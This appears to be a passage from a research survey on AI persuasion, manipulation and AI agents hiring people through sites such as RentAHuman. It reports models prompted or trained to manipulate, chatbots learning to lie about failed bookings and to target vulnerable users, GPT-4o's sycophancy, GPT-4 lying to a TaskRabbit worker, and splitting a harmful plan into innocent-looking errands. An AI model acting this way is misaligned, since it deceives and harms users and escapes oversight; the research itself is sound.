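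Counting that cost removes much of the AI's advantage. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separated persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. According to Simon, they estimate that a chatbot campaign spends $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is far from mind control.

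*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews the evidence from that year's American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, lost badly, and did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported a 1.7% reply rate. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and many used the chatbot to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

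These facts count against the claim that AI is already swinging elections by large margins. They are weaker evidence against the effect that the experiments measured. People cannot question an AI-generated advertisement as they can a chatbot. Many things also decide an election, so a party can lose badly even if its chatbots helped a little.

A small effect would also be almost impossible to detect. Suppose 1.7% of the voters a campaign texts reply, and one in 25 of those change their vote, as in the American part of the *Nature* study. The campaign would gain about 680 votes for every million people it texted, which could decide a close race but would be too few for any poll to pick up.

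A low reply rate matters less to a persuader who needs only a few people. According to Tadepalli, 10% to 20% of those who answered the chatbot stayed engaged for an hour or more, several times longer than the conversations in the experiments. If 100,000 people got such a message, 1,700 would answer and perhaps 170 to 340 would keep going for an hour. Those numbers would be of little use to a candidate but very useful to an AI looking for ten helpers. Still, people who are willing to argue about politics may not be willing to run errands for a stranger, so this shows only that scarce attention limits mass persuasion more than it limits recruitment.

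Tadepalli's second, more fundamental objection is that people who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and that they trust the AI by default. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage held in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, but they concede that people who would never sign up for such a conversation might respond differently. Trust matters too, because *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are less persuaded by a model they think is biased, and voters have good reason to expect bias from a chatbot that a campaign has sent them.

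Linch (2026), a researcher at the think tank Forethought, reaches a more moderate conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of the median person and the median professional. The experiments suggest the upper end of that range, but Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI seems to have had in the world.

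Some of the disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. Linch includes building relationships, grabbing attention and inventing ideologies, and nobody has shown that AI does those things as well as a gifted human. The British experiments measured a much narrower skill. AI could be better than a champion debater at a 14-minute text chat and still be much worse than a great politician at other kinds of persuasion.

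### Hidden use, weak tests and repeated contact

Those who remain worried have three main replies. The first is that successful persuasion may be hidden, as some covert campaigns came to light only because somebody investigated. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes how the Midas Project, a watchdog group, caught an AI-industry advocacy organisation paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. The political fund allied to that organisation said a vendor had used the platform without the fund's knowledge.

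So people do use AI covertly, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. But this doesn't show that covert operations succeed in changing minds. The same watchdog found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Someone who takes the reply too far could treat any lack of evidence as a sign of skill.

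Researchers may be underestimating how persuasive AI models can be, because ethics committees don't let them deceive people or exploit their weaknesses. A determined operator would have no such limits. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o. In the first, OpenAI paid contractors to rate the model's arguments against those of people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for debating opinions, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. In the second, researchers in Zurich later posted its arguments on the forum without telling anyone, and it reached the 98th.

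The two percentiles measure different things, because OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the Zurich figure reflects minds changed. The Zurich accounts also lied about who they were, in one case posing as a trauma counsellor. Their audience wasn't hostile either, because people post on that forum to invite disagreement. Still, the comparison suggests that a laboratory test that excludes lying can understate how persuasive a model would be if its operator let it lie. However, the small gain from persuasion training on leading commercial models suggests that they had little more to gain from this particular method.

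Repeated contact is the most important of the three replies, and researchers have tested it least. Almost everything above concerns one or a few conversations with a stranger. People may talk to the same assistant every day for years, and nobody knows whether its effects on their opinions would fade between conversations or build up. A contributor to the discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could also influence a person indirectly, through their close allies and social media feed.

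Everyday use also weakens Simon's point about attention, because people who ask a chatbot a question are already paying attention to it. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that helps progressive candidates in the United States, told Marketplace that voters ask chatbots about a race before they vote. One candidate for a transit board near Denver found that chatbots had no information about his election. To fix this, he got himself and his opponents listed on Ballotpedia, an election website.

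That candidate was trying to inform the chatbots, and a chatbot answering a voter's question isn't normally trying to change the voter's mind. But whoever runs a popular assistant could instruct it to, and people already start conversations with it on their own.

### An experiment that could decide it

Field experiments could settle much of this, but the obvious design would need too many people. Suppose researchers texted one random group of voters, left another alone and compared how the two groups voted. If the true effect were 680 votes per million, they would need about eight million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, because almost nobody they texted would reply.

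A better design would wait until people reply, then randomly assign the chatbot to discuss either the election or something neutral, so that both groups consist of people who answer such messages. If the conversation changed the votes of one in 25, the study would need about 2,450 people per group, which would mean texting around 290,000. Because the ballot is secret, the researchers would have to ask people later how they had voted, ideally in a survey that seemed unconnected with the chat. They could also randomly assign some people to one conversation, others to one a week for several months, and another group to talk with trained human canvassers.

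The result would show which of two easily confused objections is stronger. If the effect on people who answered were about as large as in the laboratory, Simon would be right that attention is the limiting factor, and the chatbots people already consult every day would be the main concern. If that effect nearly disappeared, Tadepalli's objection about willing volunteers would be stronger, and the laboratory figures would be a poor guide even for a persuader with everyone's attention.

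## Manipulation, and how training can produce it

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments persuaded people mostly by supplying facts. A persuader can also frighten people, shame them or hide its purpose, and researchers have instructed models to use these tactics and measured the results. Other researchers have found models that learned to manipulate people without being told to, because their training rewarded it.

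### Models told to manipulate

The largest test is the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

As in the persuasion experiments, participants gave their opinion on a topic before and after learning more about it. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them to one side. For half of this group, the system prompt (standing instructions that a chatbot's user usually doesn't see) told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, it gave Gemini the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent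 information.

Participants could then back their opinion with some or all of a small bonus by donating to a campaign group, staking the money on their investment plan or buying a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups and products were fictitious.

| Outcome | Slanted cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
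| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to the campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked money on the investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first three rows count only people who initially disagreed with the cards or the AI. Gemini had its largest effect on investment decisions, the only topic where its effect on spending was statistically significant. It did worst on health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stilted on medical topics. The health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive.

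These figures show that a slanted chat often influences people more than slanted reading does. We can't attribute the difference to manipulation, because no group talked to a model that argued openly for its side. Comparing the two AI groups is a better test of the tactics.

In the policy conversations, a second AI model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the prompt called for such tactics, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal, so Gemini sometimes manipulated without being told to. Using the tactics more than three times as often brought no detectable gain on any of the policy measures.

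One explanation is that some tactics help and others backfire, and a simple count adds the two kinds together. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those that blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, though, and Gemini may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. The count is also rough, because the second model's labels were about 95% accurate on clear cases but matched human judgement only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be difficult.

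The instruction to manipulate did help on two measures outside policy. It strengthened existing investment preferences in more people, and it got 55% of people to switch supplements, compared with 41% in the hidden-goal version. Nobody counted manipulative tactics in those conversations, and the hidden-goal version's ban on deception may explain some of the difference. Even so, a developer can't tell whether a model is harmless or effective by counting its manipulative phrases.

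Developers also cannot rely on users to notice manipulation. In the investment experiments, both versions of the chatbot scored 3.8 out of 5 when people rated how far its main priority was helping them make the best decision.

### A comparison with honest advice

A smaller experiment included an honest adviser, which the DeepMind study lacked. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine themselves in situations such as buying a fitness tracker or falling out with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price and a costly subscription.

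Participants rated the options, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the model tried to serve the user. A second had a hidden target. Its prompt promised 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same target and a list of manipulative tactics from the psychological literature.

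In the shopping scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases after talking to either manipulator, compared with 28% or 36% after talking to the honest adviser (Sabour and colleagues give both figures). In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the manipulators, compared with 13% with the honest adviser.

The list of tactics did not raise these rates, but it made the manipulator easier to notice. In the shopping scenarios, 29% of the people who talked to the model with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who talked to the model without it. Most people still described both models as helpful.

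Sabour and colleagues' result shows that an operator needs no expertise in psychology, because the model can work out the tactics itself. Their conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to do harm goes a little too far. The simpler manipulator also had each participant's personality scores and was prompted to consider the person's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy.

The choices were imaginary and the products had no brand names, so participants had little reason to keep their first opinion and were probably easier to sway than real shoppers. But the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to manipulate.

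There is little good evidence on how long such effects last. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 120 people, the effects of appeals to authority were still detectable a week later, and that people recovered more slowly after repeated exposure. But the researchers measured this with indices they designed themselves, and they give two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same relationship. Another team would need to repeat the study before anyone relied on it.

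### When changing people pays

In all these experiments, a person gave the model its hidden goal. Training can create a similar incentive even if nobody intends it.

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The reward often comes from people's approval, such as a click or a thumbs-up. If the system can change what people like, it can earn more approval either by getting better at giving them what they want or by getting them to want something that is easier to supply. When a system changes the wants it was meant to serve, the change is called an induced preference shift.

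Suppose a news app makes ten recommendations to a reader who likes careful reporting about her town. Each recommendation earns a score from 0 to 1 for how much she enjoys it. Good local reporting is scarce, so catering to her taste earns 0.6 each time. The app also has an endless supply of stories about celebrity quarrels. She doesn't much like them at first, so the first two earn only 0.3 each. But those two give her a taste for more, and the next eight earn 0.9 each.

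| What the app does | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caters to her present taste | 0.6 each | 0.6 each | 6.0 |
| Shifts her taste | 0.3 each | 0.9 each | 7.8 |
| Shifts her taste, scored by her original taste | 0.3 each | 0.2 each | 2.2 |

An app that maximises only the next score will cater to her current taste, because 0.6 is more than 0.3. An app that maximises the total over ten steps will shift her taste, because 7.8 is more than 6.0. Shifting scores 0.3 less than catering at each of the first two steps and 0.3 more at each later one, so the running totals are equal after four steps and shifting is ahead from the fifth. If the app gave each step's score a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before, it would still shift her taste over the ten steps as long as that fraction was above about 0.72.

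The app can do this without any programmer intending it and without having a concept of manipulation. The reader has no obvious reason to complain, since she ends up enjoying the app more than if it had catered to her. But judged by her original taste, she has received 2.2 when she could have had 6.0.

Her original taste isn't always the right standard. Someone who sits through two dull operas with a friend and then comes to love the form might produce exactly the same scores, and few people would say the friend had wronged her. Whether changing someone's preferences is manipulation depends on how it was done, including whether the person could see what was happening and object. The scores don't record this, so maximising them doesn't favour the friend's method over the app's.

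### Why short-sighted training is not a complete answer

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* how the obvious remedy in this example, training systems to optimise only for the next response, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it later receives. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its readers more predictable.

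A short-sighted learner normally ignores the second option because it does not take the later benefit into account. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" in this case because it still exists and a change in the training method can reveal it.

One such change is population-based training, in which developers train several copies of a system side by side. At intervals they replace the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best, then slightly vary the settings of all the copies. Even if each copy optimises only one step ahead, this selection favours copies whose earlier actions improved their later scores. A copy that happened to make its readers more predictable early on will score better at the next comparison and survive.

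In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way changed their users' interests earlier, faster and by a larger amount. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from users it had shaped. This worked in very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't show how strong that effect is in real life. It does show that an apparently harmless change of method can lead a system to exploit the effect. A company that tries several versions of an app for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement makes a similar selection, even if each version is optimised only for the next click.

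Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking whether a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on people's responses to past recommendations to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point. One that looked only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree.

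They also proposed a penalty based on a path, chosen by the designer, along which users' tastes could safely develop. The penalty is the difference between how much users enjoy what the system gives them and how much they would have enjoyed the same items had their tastes followed that path. If the safe path for the news reader is to keep her original taste, the penalty is 5.6 for shifting her taste (7.8 minus 2.2) and zero for catering to it. Subtracting even a third of the penalty from the app's total would make catering the better choice.

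The safe path is hard to choose. A rule that protects people's original tastes would also penalise the friend with the opera tickets. Carroll and colleagues suggest defining the safe path as the way tastes would develop "naturally", which they approximate by imagining a user who receives random recommendations. They accept that any such list of safe changes will be incomplete, and that the method will penalise some harmless systems. They pointed out that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind real recommenders have.

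*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a later paper on which Carroll also worked, puts the problem in general terms. The standard mathematical model of a decision-making system uses one fixed reward function, R, to value every outcome. The paper replaces R with a family of functions, R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ represents the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. The same celebrity story can then be worth 0.2 under one θ and 0.9 under another, and the mathematics doesn't determine which value should count.

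The paper compares eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for in this situation. Each definition either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Better engineering alone would not remove this trade-off, because designers still have to decide which changes in a person are acceptable.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Changing someone's tastes takes several steps, so a system can win approval faster by finding people who will approve of something harmful straight away. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that chatbots can learn to do this.

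The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. They trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one task, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In another task, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. They rated replies that supported them highly, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

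Real users would not all reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version of the therapy task in which only a small share did. Details in these users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour earned higher ratings than treating everyone alike, which would have lost the approval of one group or the other.

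An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations from such a system would find about two of concern. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, detected no change in this chatbot. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful advice. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, so 2% would be at least 14 million people.

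The attempted remedies only partly worked. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which would make the problem harder to find.

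The main weakness of this evidence is that language models played the users, though research with real people gives it some support. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human approval taught models to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and coding questions.

The experiment also fits the news example only loosely, because most of the harm came from winning approval within one or two exchanges, not from changing what users wanted. When Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot to plan over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. They expect manipulation to become more effective with better methods for training chatbots to plan further ahead, but their experiments do not show this. The idea that a chatbot could learn to reshape people's wants over the long term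 remains a theoretical prediction.

### The GPT-4o update

About six months after that paper appeared, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. People soon posted conversations in which the new version praised absurd business ideas or congratulated users for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

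On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that other changes might have contributed. The automated test results had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model.

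This is the clearest real case of training on user feedback going wrong as the simulations suggested it could. It is weaker evidence of manipulation, because OpenAI never isolated the effect of the ratings and nothing suggests the model picked out vulnerable people. The model flattered users so openly and widely that they noticed within days. A model that flattered only 2% of them could have gone undetected for much longer.

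OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy and treat such problems as a reason to delay a release. Testing should catch another failure that affects users in general, but the therapy experiment suggests that a test using typical users could miss one in which the model targets particular users.

### Rules and thresholds

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI. It prohibits subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

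The article applies if distorting people's behaviour is the objective or the effect of the system, and the Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended harm. This should help bring chatbots that learn to manipulate during training under the article, although a company could argue that such a chatbot's manipulation was not "purposeful".

The requirement of significant harm is a greater obstacle. A shopper steered into a bad subscription may lose only a few pounds a month, and the news reader would find it hard to name any loss. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Article 5 refers to groups as well as individuals, but someone would still have to show that the total harm was significant and that the AI system had caused it.

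The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code for the companies that build the most powerful models. A company can sign it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code focuses on the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, so it gives less coverage to cases where a chatbot misleads a lonely person.

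Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe, large-scale harm could reasonably be expected. The company used results from the experiments described above when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

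Such a threshold is hard to test directly because researchers can't ethically let a model cause serious harm to find out whether it can. They have to extrapolate from experiments with petitions and small bonuses. A threshold based on ability also misses weak models with bad incentives. The chatbot that learned to target vulnerable users was built on one of the smallest models in its family and would have fallen far below the threshold.

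OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous ability to measure before release. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and reserved these categories for risks that met a list of criteria, including that the harm be severe, measurable, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

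There is a case for this, since persuasion usually works gradually and a laboratory score reveals little about how a model will affect an election. But investigations of misuse and a ban on campaigning target customers who break the rules. They don't protect against manipulation by the model itself or the company that runs it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change looked like a mistake given that models were becoming more persuasive.

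OpenAI published the new framework ten days before it finished releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Keeping the old category would probably not have prevented that failure, because persuasion tests measure how well a model can change someone's mind, and this version agreed with users too readily. OpenAI has since signed the European code, which requires it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation anyway.

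## Hiring, deceiving and threatening people to get things done

The experiments on persuasion and manipulation measured how people rated something on a scale or whether they gave away a few pence. An AI agent may also need someone to do a physical task, such as walking to a locker to move a parcel. The agent then has to find a suitable person, give them a reason to act, check that they have done the job, and combine the result with whatever else its goal requires.

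Online labour markets already do most of this for human customers. On a site such as TaskRabbit or Fiverr, a stranger can find Dana, pay her and ask for a photograph of the delivered box. The customer combines the pieces and is the only one who needs to know what they are for.

### Why nobody objects to a small errand

People can refuse to take part in a plan only if they know it exists. Suppose a plan consists of five errands, and nine in ten people would refuse to help if they saw the whole plan. The agent gives each errand to a different stranger, and each errand looks so ordinary that only one person in fifty turns it down. The chance that all five accept when first asked is then 0.98 to the power of five, or about 90%. A refusal is only a small setback, because the agent can offer the errand to someone else.

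JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives a realistic example. Someone tells an AI agent to find out all it can about a woman's daily routine. The agent asks several workers to observe one ordinary fact each, at different places and times. None of them follows her, and none knows about the others. Only the agent and whoever instructed it see the full record of where she lives, works and sleeps. Workers who might have refused to stalk a stranger therefore don't know that they are helping to do it.

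Each of these unwitting helpers is an instrument, because the agent withheld a purpose that would have changed their answers.

Splitting a job also has drawbacks. Some pieces look suspicious however the agent describes them, because they involve restricted goods or places where staff ask questions. A worker who doesn't know what an errand is for also can't improvise. If the locker is jammed, Dana has to ask what to do, whereas an accomplice who knew the plan might find another way.

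### The TaskRabbit test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In the best-known test, GPT-4 needed a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

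The testers suggested TaskRabbit, operated the website on the model's behalf and prompted it to reason aloud, which is how they knew that the excuse was deliberate. People often leave out this help when they retell the story, and say that the machine decided to hire a human and did so by itself. OpenAI's report on the model concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources on its own. The model did come up with the lie itself, when the worker asked a question that might have ended the job.

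The test is now mainly of historical interest. It was a single conversation, so it can't show how often a model would lie, and today's agents can operate websites without someone clicking for them.

### A marketplace for agents

Three years later, two software engineers built a labour market whose intended customers were AI agents. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani put RentAHuman together in a day and a half and launched it on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

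People who want work through RentAHuman list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can connect to the site directly, without a web browser, and search these profiles or post a task. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the customer states the task and the proof required, then picks a worker or lets the agent pick one. After checking the proof, the customer releases the payment, which the site has held in escrow. heise's *Rent a human* reports that in the early days, workers were paid only if their proof, such as a photograph, fully satisfied the agent.

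Many of the first tasks were stunts. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a gimmick and reported one offer of $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and another of $5 for photographs of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing. Another customer wanted someone to collect a registered package from a post office, which is almost the same as Dana's errand. One agent asked for a person to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

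### How much hiring there is

RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles. That figure counts people who have signed up, and says nothing about whether any of them has worked.

According to Futurism's *Boss Moves*, the *Wired* writer Reece Rogers offered his services on RentAHuman for $20 an hour, heard nothing all afternoon and cut his rate to $5. He earned nothing in two days, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Months later, users told *El País* that they had received few offers or had trouble getting paid (Parolari, 2026, *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*).

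Two studies of the listings reached similar conclusions. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 listings that the site made public on 20 February. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers in total, because a single listing can have hundreds of places for the same task. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of places filled, but the highest is about 2.4%. The typical listing had 29 applications.

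*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 980 listings on RentAHuman on 31 May, about one for every 800 profiles the site now claims. Customers had already cancelled more than half of the listings, though they can cancel for many reasons. Two rival sites were almost empty.

It is harder to say how many of the customers were AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings (32.7%) came through connections meant for software. YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other listings that didn't ask anyone to do anything, and found that only 72 of the remaining 779 (9%) were labelled as having an agent or bot as the customer.

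The two studies measured different things. YeckehZaare relied on unreliable labels supplied by users or the site. In the February data, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that came through software. Mehta and Deshkumar used account codes that the site itself appears to assign, which are harder to fake. But a person can also post through a software connection, and a program can operate the ordinary website, so neither figure is a count of AI systems acting on their own.

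Some of the 99 do look automated. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Other listings required workers to send results to an address that exists only on the customer's own computer, a mistake a program is more likely to make than a person.

Even then, somebody usually started the program. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), Liteplo says that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. The Hungarian artist Peter Weiler, for example, arranged a job himself to try out the site, paying someone $70 to stand in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job".

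RentAHuman has larger ambitions, and its entry in the directory of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator mentions an AI-managed laundromat and collecting data for robotics firms. So far, there is better evidence that people will sign up on RentAHuman to work for software than that software is employing them.

Some workers need little explanation. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason, and somebody took the job. Nothing suggests the task was harmful, but the worker had no way to know whether it was.

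### What the listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 listings separately and marked those that raised a security concern. They sorted these into six types.

| What the customer wanted | Listings | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a place, organisation or person | 12 | $10 |
| Accounts opened on other websites | 8 | $13 |
| Follows and comments on social media | 5 | $1 |
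| Sign-ups that earn the customer a referral bonus | 5 | $4 |
| Someone to pose as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Help getting round login security | 1 | $60 |

The median price of $25 in the paper's summary covers all the listings, including harmless ones. Most of the suspicious work was cheaper. Customers who wanted an impostor offered much more, because the impostor would have to attend job interviews and daily meetings under someone else's name.

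These counts are rough. The six types add up to 35 listings, but elsewhere in the paper Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 as abusive, so the share is between 12% and 17%. Their definition of abuse is also broad. Seven of the twelve requests for information came from one automated system that asked workers to ring an organisation, such as a public library, and confirm facts such as its opening hours. They also counted David's Pepsi. A request to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them in person is much more worrying.

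This kind of abuse predates RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for human customers, were abusive. RentAHuman differs in that a program can do the recruiting and some tasks require a body.

They found direct evidence of people using the site's tools for fraud. They had only suggestive evidence of agents pursuing aims their operators had not approved, such as an assistant in a programmer's code editor that seemed to be hiring people for parts of its work. They found no case of an outsider hijacking an agent to post tasks, though the site's design would allow it.

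### What marketplaces and payment firms can check

In February nobody appeared to be screening the listings. A request for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as its owner wanted. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect things like offers of very low pay to very large numbers of workers. The rules flagged 52 listings, only one of them wrongly.

That result probably overstates how well the rules work, because Mehta and Deshkumar tested them on the listings they had read before writing them, and a careful fraudster could reword an advertisement. Such a filter also checks each listing separately. It might catch a customer who asks for stolen passwords, but it would pass every errand in a plan split into individually harmless tasks.

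The marketplace can detect this better than any worker can, since it can see everything a customer has ordered. It could look for tasks that repeatedly involve the same person or address. An agent could evade this check by using several accounts or sites, though it would have to keep funding them all.

Mehta and Deshkumar also want the site to limit how fast an account can post, have a person approve risky tasks and tell workers whether a listing came from software. Workers told that a listing came from software would at least know to ask who was behind it. At present the customer usually learns more about the worker than the worker learns about the customer. YeckehZaare found that 31% of listings demanded some proof of the worker's identity and 37% demanded a photograph.

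Payment firms provide a different check. Card companies and banks generally have to know who their customers are, so a payment leaves a record that the police can follow. This is less true of cryptocurrency. Payment firms can also refuse whole groups of people. When a writer for JURIST tried to register from Iran, RentAHuman told him its tasks weren't available in his country. But these checks only cover who pays and who gets paid. A bank that sees ten dollars go to a worker in Leeds can't tell whether she photographed a shopfront for a map company or a burglar.

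Another safeguard is to have a person supervise and approve the agent's payments, which RentAHuman's own documents provide for, according to Parolari. An attentive supervisor would stop an agent that had gone beyond its instructions, but this safeguard would not stop an operator who wanted the errand done.

### Who answers for the errand

If a hired task turns out to be part of a crime, a court has to decide who committed the crime. English law has long dealt with people who use unwitting helpers to commit crimes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and, suspecting nothing, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of the child's murder and did not convict his wife. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and treat the person who used her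 as the one who committed the crime.

Under the same rule, an operator who tells an AI system to arrange a robbery is guilty, but a worker who rented a van for it without knowing why is not. A worker who suspects the truth and avoids asking may also be guilty, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Responsibility is hard to assign when no human intended the crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register the company and run the meetings. The user never wanted this, the developer didn't foresee it and the workers thought it was an ordinary business. The agent planned everything, but it is not a legal person, so a court can't convict it. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

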